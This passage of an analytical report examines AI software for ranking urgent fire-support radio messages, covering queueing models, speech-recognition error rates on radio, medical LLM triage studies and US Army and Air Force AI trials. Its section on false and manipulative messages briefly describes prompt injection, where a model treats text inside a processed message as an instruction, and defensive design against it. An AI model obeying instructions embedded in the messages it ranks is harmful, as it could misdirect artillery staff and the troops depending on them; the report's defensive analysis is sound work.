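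Software that moves one kind of urgent case up the queue can delay other urgent cases. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) modeled a queue of brain scans in which software flagged blocked arteries but not bleeding. In the model, patients with bleeding waited longer than they would have without the software, and the delay grew with the workload. In a fires cell, software built to find calls for fire could similarly delay a patrol's position report. Its miss rate for that type of message would be close to 100%, even if it identified calls for fire very accurately.

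### How many flags are correct

Of 1,000 messages in the example, 100 are urgent and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 routine ones, so only half the flags are correct. Cho, Henderson and Shmoys (2022), in *Scheduling with Predictions*, give the general formula, an application of Bayes' rule:

*share of flags that are correct = cu / (cu + f(1 − u))*

Here *u* is the share of messages that are urgent, *c* the share of urgent messages caught and *f* the share of routine messages wrongly flagged. If only 1% of messages are urgent, about one in 12 of the same classifier's flags is correct. Staff who use it on a day with so few urgent messages may conclude that it is useless, although its error rates have not changed.

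Overall accuracy is even less informative, because the classifier labels 90% of messages correctly and so would a program that marked every message routine. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, warn that standard training methods tend to produce such a program when one class is rare, because they treat both kinds of error as equally bad.

### Where to set the threshold

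Most classifiers produce a probability, and a designer chooses the threshold above which a message gets a flag. Ling and Sheng give the rule for choosing it:

*threshold = cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)*

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If under-triage is nine times as harmful as over-triage, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, 1%. At these lower thresholds, the software should flag many messages that are probably routine. Similarly, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

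Elkan also shows how to correct the probabilities when the share of urgent messages changes. Suppose a classifier learned from traffic in which 10% of messages were urgent, and it gives a new message a 50% chance of being urgent. The correct figure is about 8% on a day when only 1% of messages are urgent, and 79% in a battle where 30% are urgent. The correction assumes that urgent and routine messages each look the same as before, which may not hold when the senders are under fire.

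The threshold rule assumes each error does a fixed amount of harm, but in a queue, the harm from a false flag is the delay it causes to other messages, including urgent ones. The next table shows one classifier at four thresholds, with 0.8 messages arriving per minute. The second row is the classifier from the example, and the other rows assume its scores for urgent and routine messages follow bell curves of equal width.

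| Urgent messages caught | Routine messages flagged | Flags that are correct | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed | Average urgent wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 80% | 0.86 min | 4.30 min | 1.89 min |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.93 min | 4.67 min | 1.31 min |
| 97% | 25% | 30% | 1.08 min | 5.39 min | 1.21 min |
| 99.5% | 50% | 18% | 1.43 min | 7.14 min | 1.46 min |

Flags are most often correct at the strictest setting, but urgent messages also wait longest on average. Loosening the setting shortens the wait until the flagged line becomes crowded. If the software flagged everything, the wait would be 4 minutes again. Mastrianni and colleagues found a similar peak in their model of brain scans, with the most time saved when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans.

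The best threshold also depends on the load. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* (1975) shows that with two classes, it can always be optimal to give high priority to every item that is "no worse than average", and at very high load to practically all items. In the example, where handling times are equal, this means flagging every message with at least a 10% chance of being urgent. As the load rises, low-priority messages wait so long that only those most certain to be routine should be left in that class. A designer who sets the threshold during a quiet exercise would therefore tend to set it too high for a battle.

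### Ranking by probability

A flag discards information, since it treats a message with an 11% chance of being urgent the same as one with a 99% chance. Argon and Ziya (2009), in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, studied a queue in which the operator knows only the probability that each item is important. If the harm from waiting rises steadily with time, adding classes reduces the total harm, and ranking every item by its probability reduces it more than any fixed number of classes does. Merging classes has the opposite effect. For example, the federal rules in the eCFR give flash, immediate and priority messages the same treatment on international public circuits, so a flash message no longer goes ahead of the other two.

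The ranking should also depend on how long each message takes to handle. When message types are known, the standard rule is to divide the harm done by a minute's delay by the handling time, and to take the message with the highest result first. If delay is equally harmful for both, a cease-fire order that takes 10 seconds to handle should go before a call for fire that takes two minutes. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) traces this rule to work in the 1950s and 1960s.

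The result changes if each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the one before. In Argon and Ziya's simulations of this case, ranking purely by probability performed poorly, while using two classes worked well. This is probably because higher-scoring messages can keep overtaking a low-scoring one, however long it has waited.

*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) proposes a remedy, a rule that raises a message's priority as it waits and corrects for the classifier's known error rates. Suppose the penalty for delay is 100 points for an urgent message and 1 for a routine one, multiplied by the minutes already waited. Half the flagged messages are routine, so the average for a flagged message is 50.5 points. One unflagged message in 82 is urgent, so the average for an unflagged message is about 2.2. After waiting 23 minutes, an unflagged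 message would overtake a flagged one that had waited one minute. Without the correction for classifier errors, that would take 100 minutes.

Another option is to put messages that the software can't classify in a separate group. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (Van der Zee and Theil, 1961) proposed a "mixed" group for uncertain cases. *KinyaMed* (2026), which describes a system for sorting patients, puts such cases above those labeled urgent and below only the critical ones, because the system has no information about them. It also allows fixed rules to raise a case's priority but never to lower it, though its list of rules is still empty because no clinician has approved one. A fire support system could use the same kind of rule to put every danger-close call at the top.

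### What the model leaves out

**Messages expire.** In the radar scenario described earlier, a detection is useless after a minute or two. When 0.8 messages arrive per minute, the flagged messages in the example wait 0.93 minutes on average, but about one in seven waits more than two minutes, and by then the target may have gone. Without ranking, more than half wait that long. Staff may also waste time on expired messages unless the software removes them, but it can remove a current message by mistake.

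**Messages are linked.** The formulas treat each message as separate and its urgency as fixed on arrival, so they leave out cases like the patrol's position report. Errors can also be linked. One noisy radio may spoil five messages in a row, possibly during the busiest hour.

People who discover that certain words move a message up the list will use them more. Suppose this leads the classifier to flag half of all routine messages, while it still catches 90% of urgent ones. Only one flag in six is then correct. If messages arrive at 0.95 a minute, a missed urgent message waits 39 minutes, compared with 19 with no ranking.

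**Checking takes time.** The example assumes that sorting takes no time. Sun and colleagues studied sorting done by the operator and found that it helps most when traffic is neither very light nor very heavy. Software sorts almost instantly, but somebody may have to check its output, and *Queue & AI* (2026) points out that every minute of checking delays all the messages behind it. If checking adds six seconds to each message in the example, the wait for a missed message rises from 4.7 minutes to 9.6 when 0.8 messages arrive per minute. At 0.95 per minute, the load exceeds 100% and the queue never clears.

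## How accurate are speech and language models on urgent, noisy messages?

The classifier's error rates in the queueing example were assumptions, and public measurements on fire-support traffic are lacking. The closest evidence on transcription comes from air-traffic and police radio, and the closest evidence on ranking comes from medical studies of how well language models sort patients by urgency.

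### Speech recognition on real radio

Speech recognition software is now very accurate on clear speech. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026), the best system gets about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5–12% when they speak spontaneously. Radio speech is harder to transcribe, partly because radio transmits only a narrow band of frequencies. Dargis, Znotins and colleagues (2026), who collected real operational radio traffic in Latvian, note that general collections of recorded speech contain very little like it.

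Air traffic control resembles the call for fire more than most radio traffic does, because controllers and pilots use set phrases, call signs and strings of digits, and read instructions back. Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, adapted a model to Southeast Asian accents. *ATCCaps* (2026) reports tests of one adapted model on two sets of recordings. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a language model that takes in audio directly. Police radio is less orderly. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, ran two general-purpose models on it without adapting them.

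| Radio traffic | Measured by | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, Southeast Asian accents | Wee and colleagues | 9.8% |
| Air traffic, new test set | *ATCCaps* | 14.9% |
| Air traffic, Czech accents | Chung | 16.7% |
| Air traffic, Czech accents | *ATCCaps* | 20.0% |
| Police, Baltimore | Chaparala and colleagues | 36–37% |
| Police, Chicago | Chaparala and colleagues | 34–44% |

Set phrases alone don't seem to cause speech models much trouble. The type of model Chung used got only 1.2% of words wrong on clean recordings of controllers in simulated air traffic, though the recordings have just 10 speakers. A trained observer's call for fire probably resembles air-traffic speech, while a call from an ambushed truck driver may be closer to police radio.

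Adapting a speech model to local traffic can reduce its errors somewhat. Chaparala and colleagues retrained a model on transcripts it had produced from Chicago police radio, after filtering out implausible ones, and its error rate fell from 34% to 31%. In preliminary experiments, training on another city's recordings sometimes made results worse. An army that tunes a model on one division's traffic should therefore test it again before giving it to another division.

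Military developers publish less. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes Griselda, a Ukrainian platform that processes intercepted Russian communications. Its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimates that AI replaces 99% of the human work in transcription and analysis, but this figure doesn't show how many transcripts are wrong.

### Why one wrong digit matters so much

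Granite 21's invented call for fire is 26 words long when read aloud, counting each digit as a word. If the software drops "the" or writes "eight" instead of "three" in the grid, the word error rate is 3.8% either way, but the wrong digit moves the reported target location five kilometers. A reader can restore a missing "the" from the words around it. Almost any digit could appear in a grid, so nothing in the sentence shows that "eight" is wrong.

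The harm from a wrong digit depends on its position. In each half of a six-digit grid, the first digit gives tens of kilometers, the second gives kilometers and the third gives hundreds of meters. If software got each digit right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Real errors tend to cluster in the noisiest transmissions, so more than 74% of grids would probably be fully correct, and the incorrect ones would have more wrong digits.

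Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured in *VoiceCodeBench* how well average error rates predict mistakes in exact values, such as phone numbers, reference codes and web addresses. They had 85 people dictate 300 workplace messages containing 1,482 of these values and ran 19 speech systems on the recordings. The system with the fewest word errors (4.3%) ranked twelfth at recovering the values. Even the best systems got every value right in only 69% of the messages.

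Across the 19 systems, the correlation between word error rate and the share of values recovered was −0.28, where −1 would mean that fewer word errors always went with more correct values. This result depends on how the researchers count errors. An earlier version of the benchmark, which had 12 systems and counted phone numbers written as numerals as errors, gave −0.73.

Many of the failures were in web addresses and computer commands, which don't appear in calls for fire. The systems did better on numbers and measurements, recovering 94% of them, but they still got about one in 16 wrong in careful dictation with no radio noise. The researchers work for Besimple AI, the company that funded the study.

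Emergency medicine has a similar problem. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compared 12 speech models on 480 recordings of conversations between bystanders and medical technicians. A model's error rate on the whole conversation did not always match its error rate on words describing symptoms.

A transcript can also be more useful than its average error rate suggests. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) describes a test on 250 radio calls at an airport without a control tower. The transcripts had fairly high word error rates, but a language model could usually work out which aircraft was calling and what its pilot intended. Software might similarly recognize a garbled message as a call for fire from troops in contact and rank it high, even if the grid reference is unusable.

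### Can software tell when a transcript is bad?

A fires cell could cope with many bad transcripts if the software marked them for a person to replay. Speech models produce a confidence score for each word, and the software could mark messages with low scores. The police radio study suggests that this may not work on very noisy audio.

Chaparala and colleagues wanted to discard bad transcripts before using the rest for training. They started with 23.7 hours of Baltimore audio, which one model had transcribed with an average error rate of 39%. Discarding transcripts below a standard confidence threshold still left 23.6 hours. When they checked the model's transcripts against human ones, only 5.6 hours had an error rate of 20% or less. A stricter threshold might have caught more bad transcripts.

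They had more success asking a separate language model whether each transcript made sense as police radio from that city. It rejected about a third of the audio, and the error rate of the rest was 33%. A larger model did no better overall. When the researchers repeated the process for three rounds, the language model accepted more transcripts each time, but the error rate of the accepted ones rose. The researchers suspect that retraining made the transcripts more plausible without making them more accurate. That would be bad in a fires cell, because staff are more likely to question obvious nonsense than a plausible sentence with the wrong grid.

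Read-backs offer an independent check. In one of Chung's case studies, a controller told a pilot to descend to flight level 110 and the pilot read back 130. The software extracted both values, and comparing them exposed the error. Chung estimates that the three steps together take about 2.4 seconds, a delay that a fires cell could accept.

The extraction step needs work. The model extracted every call sign, command and value correctly in only 21 of 56 test transmissions. It was good at call signs (an F-score of 0.96) but much weaker on values (0.67). Chung blames much of the gap on inconsistent labels. For example, one label included the word "at" in "at one four knots", while the model left it out. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the true error rate for values unknown.

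### Sorting patients' messages by urgency

The best public tests of language models that rank urgency are medical. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) sorted 300 messages from a health website into four categories: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. An AI model proposed the labels, and two researchers reviewed them all and changed 38%. No clinician settled the disputed cases, so some of the final labels may be wrong.

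Six language models, mostly small ones, then classified the messages. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average F-score of 0.475 across the four categories. The best conventional classifier, trained on 700 labeled messages, scored 0.378, but the difference could be due to chance. Larger and newer models may do considerably better.

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate, ranking only 5.3% of all messages too low. But it ranked 10 of the 26 emergencies one category too low. The overall rate looks low because nearly half of the messages belonged in the lowest category, self-care, and so couldn't be ranked too low. A buyer of triage software should therefore ask what share of urgent messages it ranks too low.

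GPT-4o-mini put 62 of the 63 most serious messages in one of the top two categories, but it was significantly less accurate overall than the other three leading models, probably because it over-triaged so much. None of the four models placed an emergency in either of the bottom two categories. This is encouraging, but there were only 26 emergencies, so the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 11%.

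### Is agreement between two models a safe signal?

One way to save staff time is to run two models, accept the label when they agree and send the message to a person when they don't. Zhou and Li simulated this with five pairs of models. People would have had to review 32–43% of the messages. The table shows how often the pairs were right about the rest.

| Label that both models gave | Share correct, across the five pairs |
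|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine appointment | 54–63% |
| Clinician review within 24–48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency care | 45–56% |

When two models agreed that a message needed review within 24 to 48 hours, they were wrong roughly three-quarters of the time. Most of these errors were probably over-triage, meaning that the message was less urgent than its label. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 agreed on this label for 66 messages, and 49 of those labels were wrong. At most 16 of the 49 messages could have been emergencies, because the pair had correctly identified 10 of the 26 emergencies. At least 33 were therefore over-triaged. Every model had instructions to choose the more serious label when in doubt, so it isn't surprising that they made the same mistake.

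Agreement on the lowest category, self-care, was much more reliable, but errors there are more dangerous because every message that both models wrongly labeled self-care was under-triaged, and under this scheme no person would look at it. If a fires cell set aside 500 messages a day because two models labeled them routine, and 6% of those labels were wrong, 30 messages a day would wait too long or go unread. Staff would at least need to check a random sample of those messages.

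Agreement is even weaker evidence when both models read the same transcript. If the speech recognizer writes 512 884 instead of 512 834, two language models will probably extract the same wrong grid. A second speech recognizer working from the original audio would be a better check. A radar detection would be better still, because it doesn't depend on the radio call.

### Emergency departments and emergency calls

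*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the harder task of assigning emergency patients to one of five urgency levels. It used case studies from a training handbook, records from a Korean hospital that three experts had relabeled, and US hospital records with the triage nurses' original labels. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the right level, first with instructions alone and then with 40 similar past cases added.

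| Test cases | Instructions alone | With similar past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook case studies | 79% | 82% |
| Korean hospital records | 52% | 72% |
| US hospital records | 57% | 68% |

The model did much better on the handbook's tidy cases than on real patients. Armies that test triage software on scripted exercise messages may therefore overestimate its accuracy, although part of the gap may have arisen because the hospital records contained less information and the nurses' labels were sometimes wrong. The past cases helped most on the Korean records, even though those cases came from a different hospital.

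On the US records, GPT-4o assigned the most urgent level less often than the nurses had. Lee and colleagues call this a calibration problem. In a fires cell, a model with the same tendency might rank a call from troops about to be overrun only slightly above an ordinary request.

The researchers also looked for bias by changing only the sex and race in each patient's record. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where 1 is the most urgent. Other models showed different patterns, and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, showed no significant bias. The cause is unknown, but the researchers speculate that it is a side effect of the training used to align models with human values.

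Fire-support messages don't usually give a sender's race, but they contain other details that shouldn't affect urgency, such as a unit's name or how fluently the caller speaks English. A developer could test the effect of these details in the same way, by changing one and checking whether the message's urgency ranking changes.

Emergency telephone calls are closer to battlefield radio, but the available test is much less informative. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one AI played the caller and another played the dispatcher. Four physicians assessed 100 of these conversations and judged that the AI dispatcher contacted the right services in 94% and gave advice in 91%.

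The conversations contained no real callers or background noise, and the study did not measure under-triage. It estimated response times from the number of utterances. The most useful finding for fire support may be that the AI dispatcher sometimes settled on the wrong type of emergency too early in the call. A model that ranks a radio message after its first transmission could make the same mistake, because "danger close" comes in the third.

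### What carries over to fire support

These error rates don't apply to fire support. The patients wrote their messages or spoke to a nurse, so no speech recognizer had garbled the text. They mostly described their own condition, and each case could be assessed separately. In a fires cell, a patrol's position report can become urgent because of another message, and none of these tests required a model to connect two messages.

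Medical urgency is also more stable than military priority. Severe chest pain is always an emergency, but the priority of a mortar position depends on the commander's plan, which may change overnight. A model can't determine that priority from general knowledge, so staff would have to test whether it follows the current priorities.

The patterns of error are more likely to carry over to fire support. Models had the most trouble with the middle categories, where the text often left out the detail needed to choose the right one. Many messages in a fires cell are similarly incomplete. Showing a model similar past cases would probably help here too, provided somebody has checked how urgent those cases really were.

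### Code words, jamming and old information

Armies change call signs and code words to keep outsiders from following their messages, so a model trained on last month's traffic may not have seen some of the current ones. Speech recognizers choose the most probable words for the sounds they receive, so an unfamiliar code word may be transcribed as a common word that sounds similar. Even in air traffic control, where the vocabulary is public, *ATCCaps* reports that the remaining errors often involved long call signs and place names.

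Retraining a model every time the codes change would be impractical. Staff could instead give the software the day's list of codes, just as the airport test gave a general-purpose model background on local radio calls. The list would need the same protection as any other codebook. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes a NATO research team that also stressed the need for accurate knowledge of military jargon.

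Jamming and weak signals remove parts of messages. The closest public test of this is *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a synthetic voice to read license plates in the phonetic alphabet ("alfa", "bravo" and so on), then corrupted the digital signal with bursts of errors. Twenty-nine online volunteers listened to each recording once and typed the plate, and three speech recognition setups transcribed the same recordings.

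Two versions of the Whisper speech model did about as well as human volunteers on the type of digital radio that emergency services use when the signal was least corrupted. As the bursts of corruption grew longer, the volunteers did increasingly better than the software. The models date from about 2023, and newer ones may cope better. But the volunteers had no radio training, so experienced operators might also do better. The result suggests keeping a human listener available for damaged transmissions.

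Missing words can also reverse a message's meaning. If interference removes the first two words of "do not fire on grid 512 834", the remaining text looks like a garbled call for fire. Software should mark the gap in the transcript and request the message again, rather than hide the gap by filling it with likely words. Staff should also be able to replay the audio.

An accurately transcribed message can also be out of date. When a jammed channel clears, an hour of delayed reports may arrive at once. Nothing in the words "Patrol at the bridge" shows when the message was sent, so the software has to record the time of transmission as well as the time of arrival. The medical researchers faced a similar problem and instructed the models to separate active symptoms from those that had already passed. Fire-support software would likewise need to distinguish a unit that is under fire from one that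 was under fire this morning.

### False and manipulative messages

None of the medical tests involved an opponent trying to defeat the system, though patients may exaggerate. In war, an enemy may send false requests or false position reports. Triage software judges urgency mainly from a message's content, so a convincing false message can get a high rank.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They receive their instructions and the messages they process as text, and they sometimes treat part of a message as an instruction. Johansson and Riihonen list prompt injection among the risks for military use, and access control as a safeguard. They compiled the list by questioning Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, so it shows that the risk is well known but doesn't measure how often prompt injection succeeds.

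The most basic defense is to authenticate the sender before the software ranks the message. Armies already do this with encrypted radios and challenges that only a genuine sender can answer. Authentication shows that a message came from an approved radio or person, but not that its content is true. The enemy may have captured the radio, or an honest observer may have been deceived. High-ranking messages still need confirmation from a separate source where time allows.

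Designers can also limit the damage a manipulated model could do. If the model can only fill in a form, and fixed rules rank the messages, a hostile message has fewer ways to affect the queue. The model should not be able to delete messages, change the commander's priorities or lower the rank of other senders' messages.

Some genuine callers will fail strict authentication. The truck driver in the ambush may not have the right codes, or may be too frightened to use them correctly. If the software puts every unauthenticated message at the bottom of the queue, some of the most urgent calls will wait longest. It is safer to pass these messages straight to a person, who can ask the driver a question that only a member of the unit could answer.

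## What have armies found when they tried AI in artillery command posts?

Since 2025, the US military has tried AI on several command-post jobs close to message triage, including spotting targets in drone video, planning artillery strikes and matching weapons to targets. The organizers usually report that the work went faster. No trial was designed to test message triage itself, and none of the published results include a count of urgent messages that software missed or ranked too low. Most of the evidence comes from the services and officers who ran the trials, and some comes from a company that sells the software.

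### The Ivy Sting exercises

The 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson, Colorado, has been the Army's main test unit for NGC2. In September 2025 it began a series of exercises called Ivy Sting, held about every other month, each with more guns, users or tasks than the last.

In the first trial, an observer on a hill sent a digital request, and one howitzer fired in response. *'It's about lethal formations'* (Heininger, 2025) reports that the division received AXS on a Sunday night, trained artillery soldiers on it the next day and fired live rounds with it that afternoon. This suggests that soldiers who already know the job can learn the software quickly.

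Later that week, the division fired with the new system and AFATDS side by side. This was the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the series, but the Army's account gives no times or error counts. It quotes a lieutenant who found the new system easier to troubleshoot and its maps clearer. AFATDS also ran on old communications equipment, so even timed results would not have shown how much of any difference came from the software.

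Ivy Sting 2, in November 2025, used three guns and added a drone and AI. The U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) is a transcript of a press briefing held during the exercise. In it, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, says that the team spent a week training AI models to recognize "hulks", the old vehicles the division uses for target practice. When a model identified a hulk in the drone's video as a tank, the identification generated a fire mission.

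When a reporter asked how much faster the AI made the process, Ellis said that it did help, but "I don't know that I've got the measurable". The test showed that a detection in a video can start a fire mission. Because it focused on one target whose rough location the team already knew, it couldn't show how often the model would miss a camouflaged vehicle that the team didn't know about.

Joe Welch, who led NGC2 for the Army, argued at the same briefing that even false detections save time, because soldiers can reject them quickly and are "not searching everywhere". This is a fair point about over-triage, but if soldiers look mainly at what the software marks, they are less likely to find a vehicle it missed.

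Ellis described triage as a future use of AI, which would help the staff "prioritize and triage those feeds" as more video arrived. The exercise also left out much of the checking that slows real missions. The division controls the airspace over its own range, and the airspace software it was demonstrating did not yet connect to AXS. Ellis planned to add airspace clearance at Ivy Sting 3 and to go from four strands of activity to 12 or 13 by Ivy Sting 5, including resupply and casualty evacuation. The later exercises should have produced a more realistic mix of competing messages.

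By Ivy Sting 3, in December, the division had trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander decided whether to fire. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Heininger (2025) also quotes Col. Chris Anderson, the project manager for data and AI, as saying that storage and computing power hardly constrain AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". In Ivy Sting 2, the drone's video went to the cloud before the AI models processed it. A command post that loses its link to the cloud would need a model small enough to run on its own computers, and somebody would have to measure that model's accuracy separately.

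### Lightning Surge in Hawaii

The 25th Infantry Division tested NGC2's data and applications, mostly on radios and computers it already had. Between its first and second Lightning Surge exercises, the division built a digital path from its sensors to its guns. At Lightning Surge 2, in February 2026, a private 5G network carried fire missions from the fire direction officer to the guns, with satellite radios as a backup. The U.S. Army says this was the first time private 5G was the main pathway for that step.

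The Army's article says that the division "accelerated its digital kill chain in just three months". Three months is how long the work took, and the article doesn't give the time for a fire mission before or after.

New algorithms selected which sensor data to publish on the artillery headquarters' shared map. This is closer to triage than anything reported from Ivy Sting. Like routing software, these algorithms can keep a report from the people who need it. A useful test would compare the map with everything the sensors sent, but the article mentions no such check.

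### From "nowhere near" to "ready to scale"

These exercises led up to Project Convergence-Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 across the whole division, in desert heat and against a dedicated opposing force. On July 29 the Army announced that NGC2 was "ready to scale" across the force. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that the system shortened the process from detection to strike and let soldiers deal with more targets in less time, but again gives no figures. Ellis was more guarded in the same article, calling NGC2 "functional but not optimized".

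Nine months earlier, the Army had seemed much less confident. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* covered an October 2025 speech by Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programs. Its subheading paraphrased leaders as saying the technology was "nowhere near what it needs to be". Lozano was milder, saying "we continue to wait for technology to completely catch up", but he was still admitting that the tools weren't ready.

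Lozano was discussing AI that would help control missile and air-defense fire. According to the article, language models could not yet reason spatially or follow a battle in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan. The July 2026 announcement, by contrast, was about NGC2's network, shared data and applications, which an army can use even if the AI in them is immature.

The main changes between September 2025 and July 2026 were in the size of the system and how well its parts connected. The trials grew from one gun to a division, and the Army and its contractors agreed on a common baseline for the shared data. Language models have improved a great deal since Lozano spoke, so his assessment may be out of date. But in its announcement, the Army doesn't report testing the abilities he said were missing.

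The system has continued to change since July. A corps at Fort Hood, Texas, was the first unit to replace its older network under the new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for NGC2 applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). It was also trying to bring the two divisions' prototypes together by the end of the year, an effort led by the defense company Anduril (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). Other units may therefore receive software that differs from what either division tested.

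Money and organization will also affect the results. The commander responsible for fielding NGC2 says the schedule depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Many units aren't built to use more data, Myers (2026) reports in *The Army wants its units to use more data*. The 4th Infantry Division had engineers from private companies working alongside its soldiers, and an ordinary division may not.

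### A vendor's "21-times faster"

The largest speed gains reported for NGC2 come from a vendor, the Texas AI company Striveworks. Its product, Chariot Forge, merges target reports, checks them against the commander's guidance, recommends weapons and prepares fire missions for a person to approve. According to *Machine-Speed Fires*, a promotional article from SoldierMod, the company reports that at NGC2 exercises throughput was "up to 21-times faster" and target fusion more than 40 times faster than with manual processes.

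The article doesn't describe the manual process or report the number of missions or the errors made with either method. "Up to" means that 21 is the best result, and the typical one could be much lower.

Even if the figure for target fusion is accurate, it applies to only one step. Suppose a mission takes two minutes, including 30 seconds to work out which reports describe the same target. Making that step 40 times faster saves about 29 seconds, which shortens the mission by 24%. The figure also doesn't measure whether the software merged the right reports.

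The article calls the product "human-on-the-loop" but also says that commanders keep authority over every lethal decision, which sounds more like "human-in-the-loop".

### CamoGPT against human planners

In May 2025, the 41st Field Artillery Brigade, stationed in Germany, compared human planners with CamoGPT, a language model that an Army AI center developed for use on a classified network. *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, by Maxwell, Roger and Davis, describes the five-day test, which was part of the exercise Swift Response 25.

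The planners gave CamoGPT the expected enemy positions, a list of the most valuable targets, surveillance coverage, ammunition forecasts and the plan for friendly movements. It then wrote several plans for artillery and rocket strikes. Each plan ranked the targets by priority, set the sequence of fires and forecast the resupply needed. CamoGPT did not rank incoming messages.

CamoGPT produced workable plans in under five minutes, faster than the human planners. It also exposed gaps in surveillance, flaws in the order of fires and ammunition limits that a hurried staff might overlook. But it was weak at coordinating fires with troop movements and at planning deception. It could not analyze terrain, and it lacked the judgment to interpret the commander's intent.

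The officers who ran the pilot also assessed it, and they don't report how many of the flaws CamoGPT found were real or how many it missed. They also don't say whether the five minutes included preparing the documents and correcting the plans. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a model can produce a useful first draft than that its priorities are right.

CamoGPT also struggled with poorly structured inputs. This would be a serious problem in a fires cell, where a frightened driver's radio call has almost no structure, but a minor one for planners who have hours to prepare a neat file.

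### A commercial model and 40 reports

A smaller test came closer to the problem of connecting one message with another. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which a group of student officers used a series of reports that arrived during the exercise to work out which of five possible plans an enemy was following. The group had no intelligence officer, so it used Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

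The students first gave Claude the scenario documents, templates for staff products, and instructions to cite its sources and ask for clarification when information was missing or contradictory. They then entered each of the 40 reports word for word. Each time, Claude explained how the new report related to earlier ones and which enemy plan it supported. About every ten reports, it also produced a spreadsheet for the students to debate.

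At the end, Claude gave a 60–65% probability to an attack around the defenders' flank at the town of Lop Buri and 30–35% to an attack at another town, Tak Fa. The students thought Claude gave too little weight to the heavy bridging equipment the enemy had moved toward Tak Fa. They chose not to correct Claude so that they could see how later reports affected its view and their own.

Claude's final assessment still listed the reports about the bridges first among the evidence for Tak Fa, so the dispute was about how much they mattered. Noll and McConnell don't say which plan the exercise's designers had chosen, so readers can't tell whether the students' or the model's assessment was better. They also had no comparison group working without AI.

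A model could keep track of 40 linked reports, which is encouraging, but the reports were clean and typed, with time for debate between them. The students could also spot the disagreement because they had read all 40. A staff that needs triage software because it can't read everything couldn't check the model this way.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most detailed public comparison of people and software in command-post work comes from the Air Force. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) bring companies and military crews together for about two weeks to build and test tools for battle management, which means directing forces during a fight. Teams in the first sprint, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, had to develop working software, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management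 decisions*.

The next two experiments produced figures for both people and machines.

| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for a known target | Plan a full course of action |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality of people's options | No percentage published | 48% valid |
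| Quality of software's options | "On par" with people | 97% valid for the best tool |

In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, six industry teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, then built software to help them. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two vendors each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

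An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 300 options would need 50 minutes for one problem, which is more time than is available. The Department of War also says that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 options would be invalid. The software would have created a new triage problem, because another program would need to choose which options to show.

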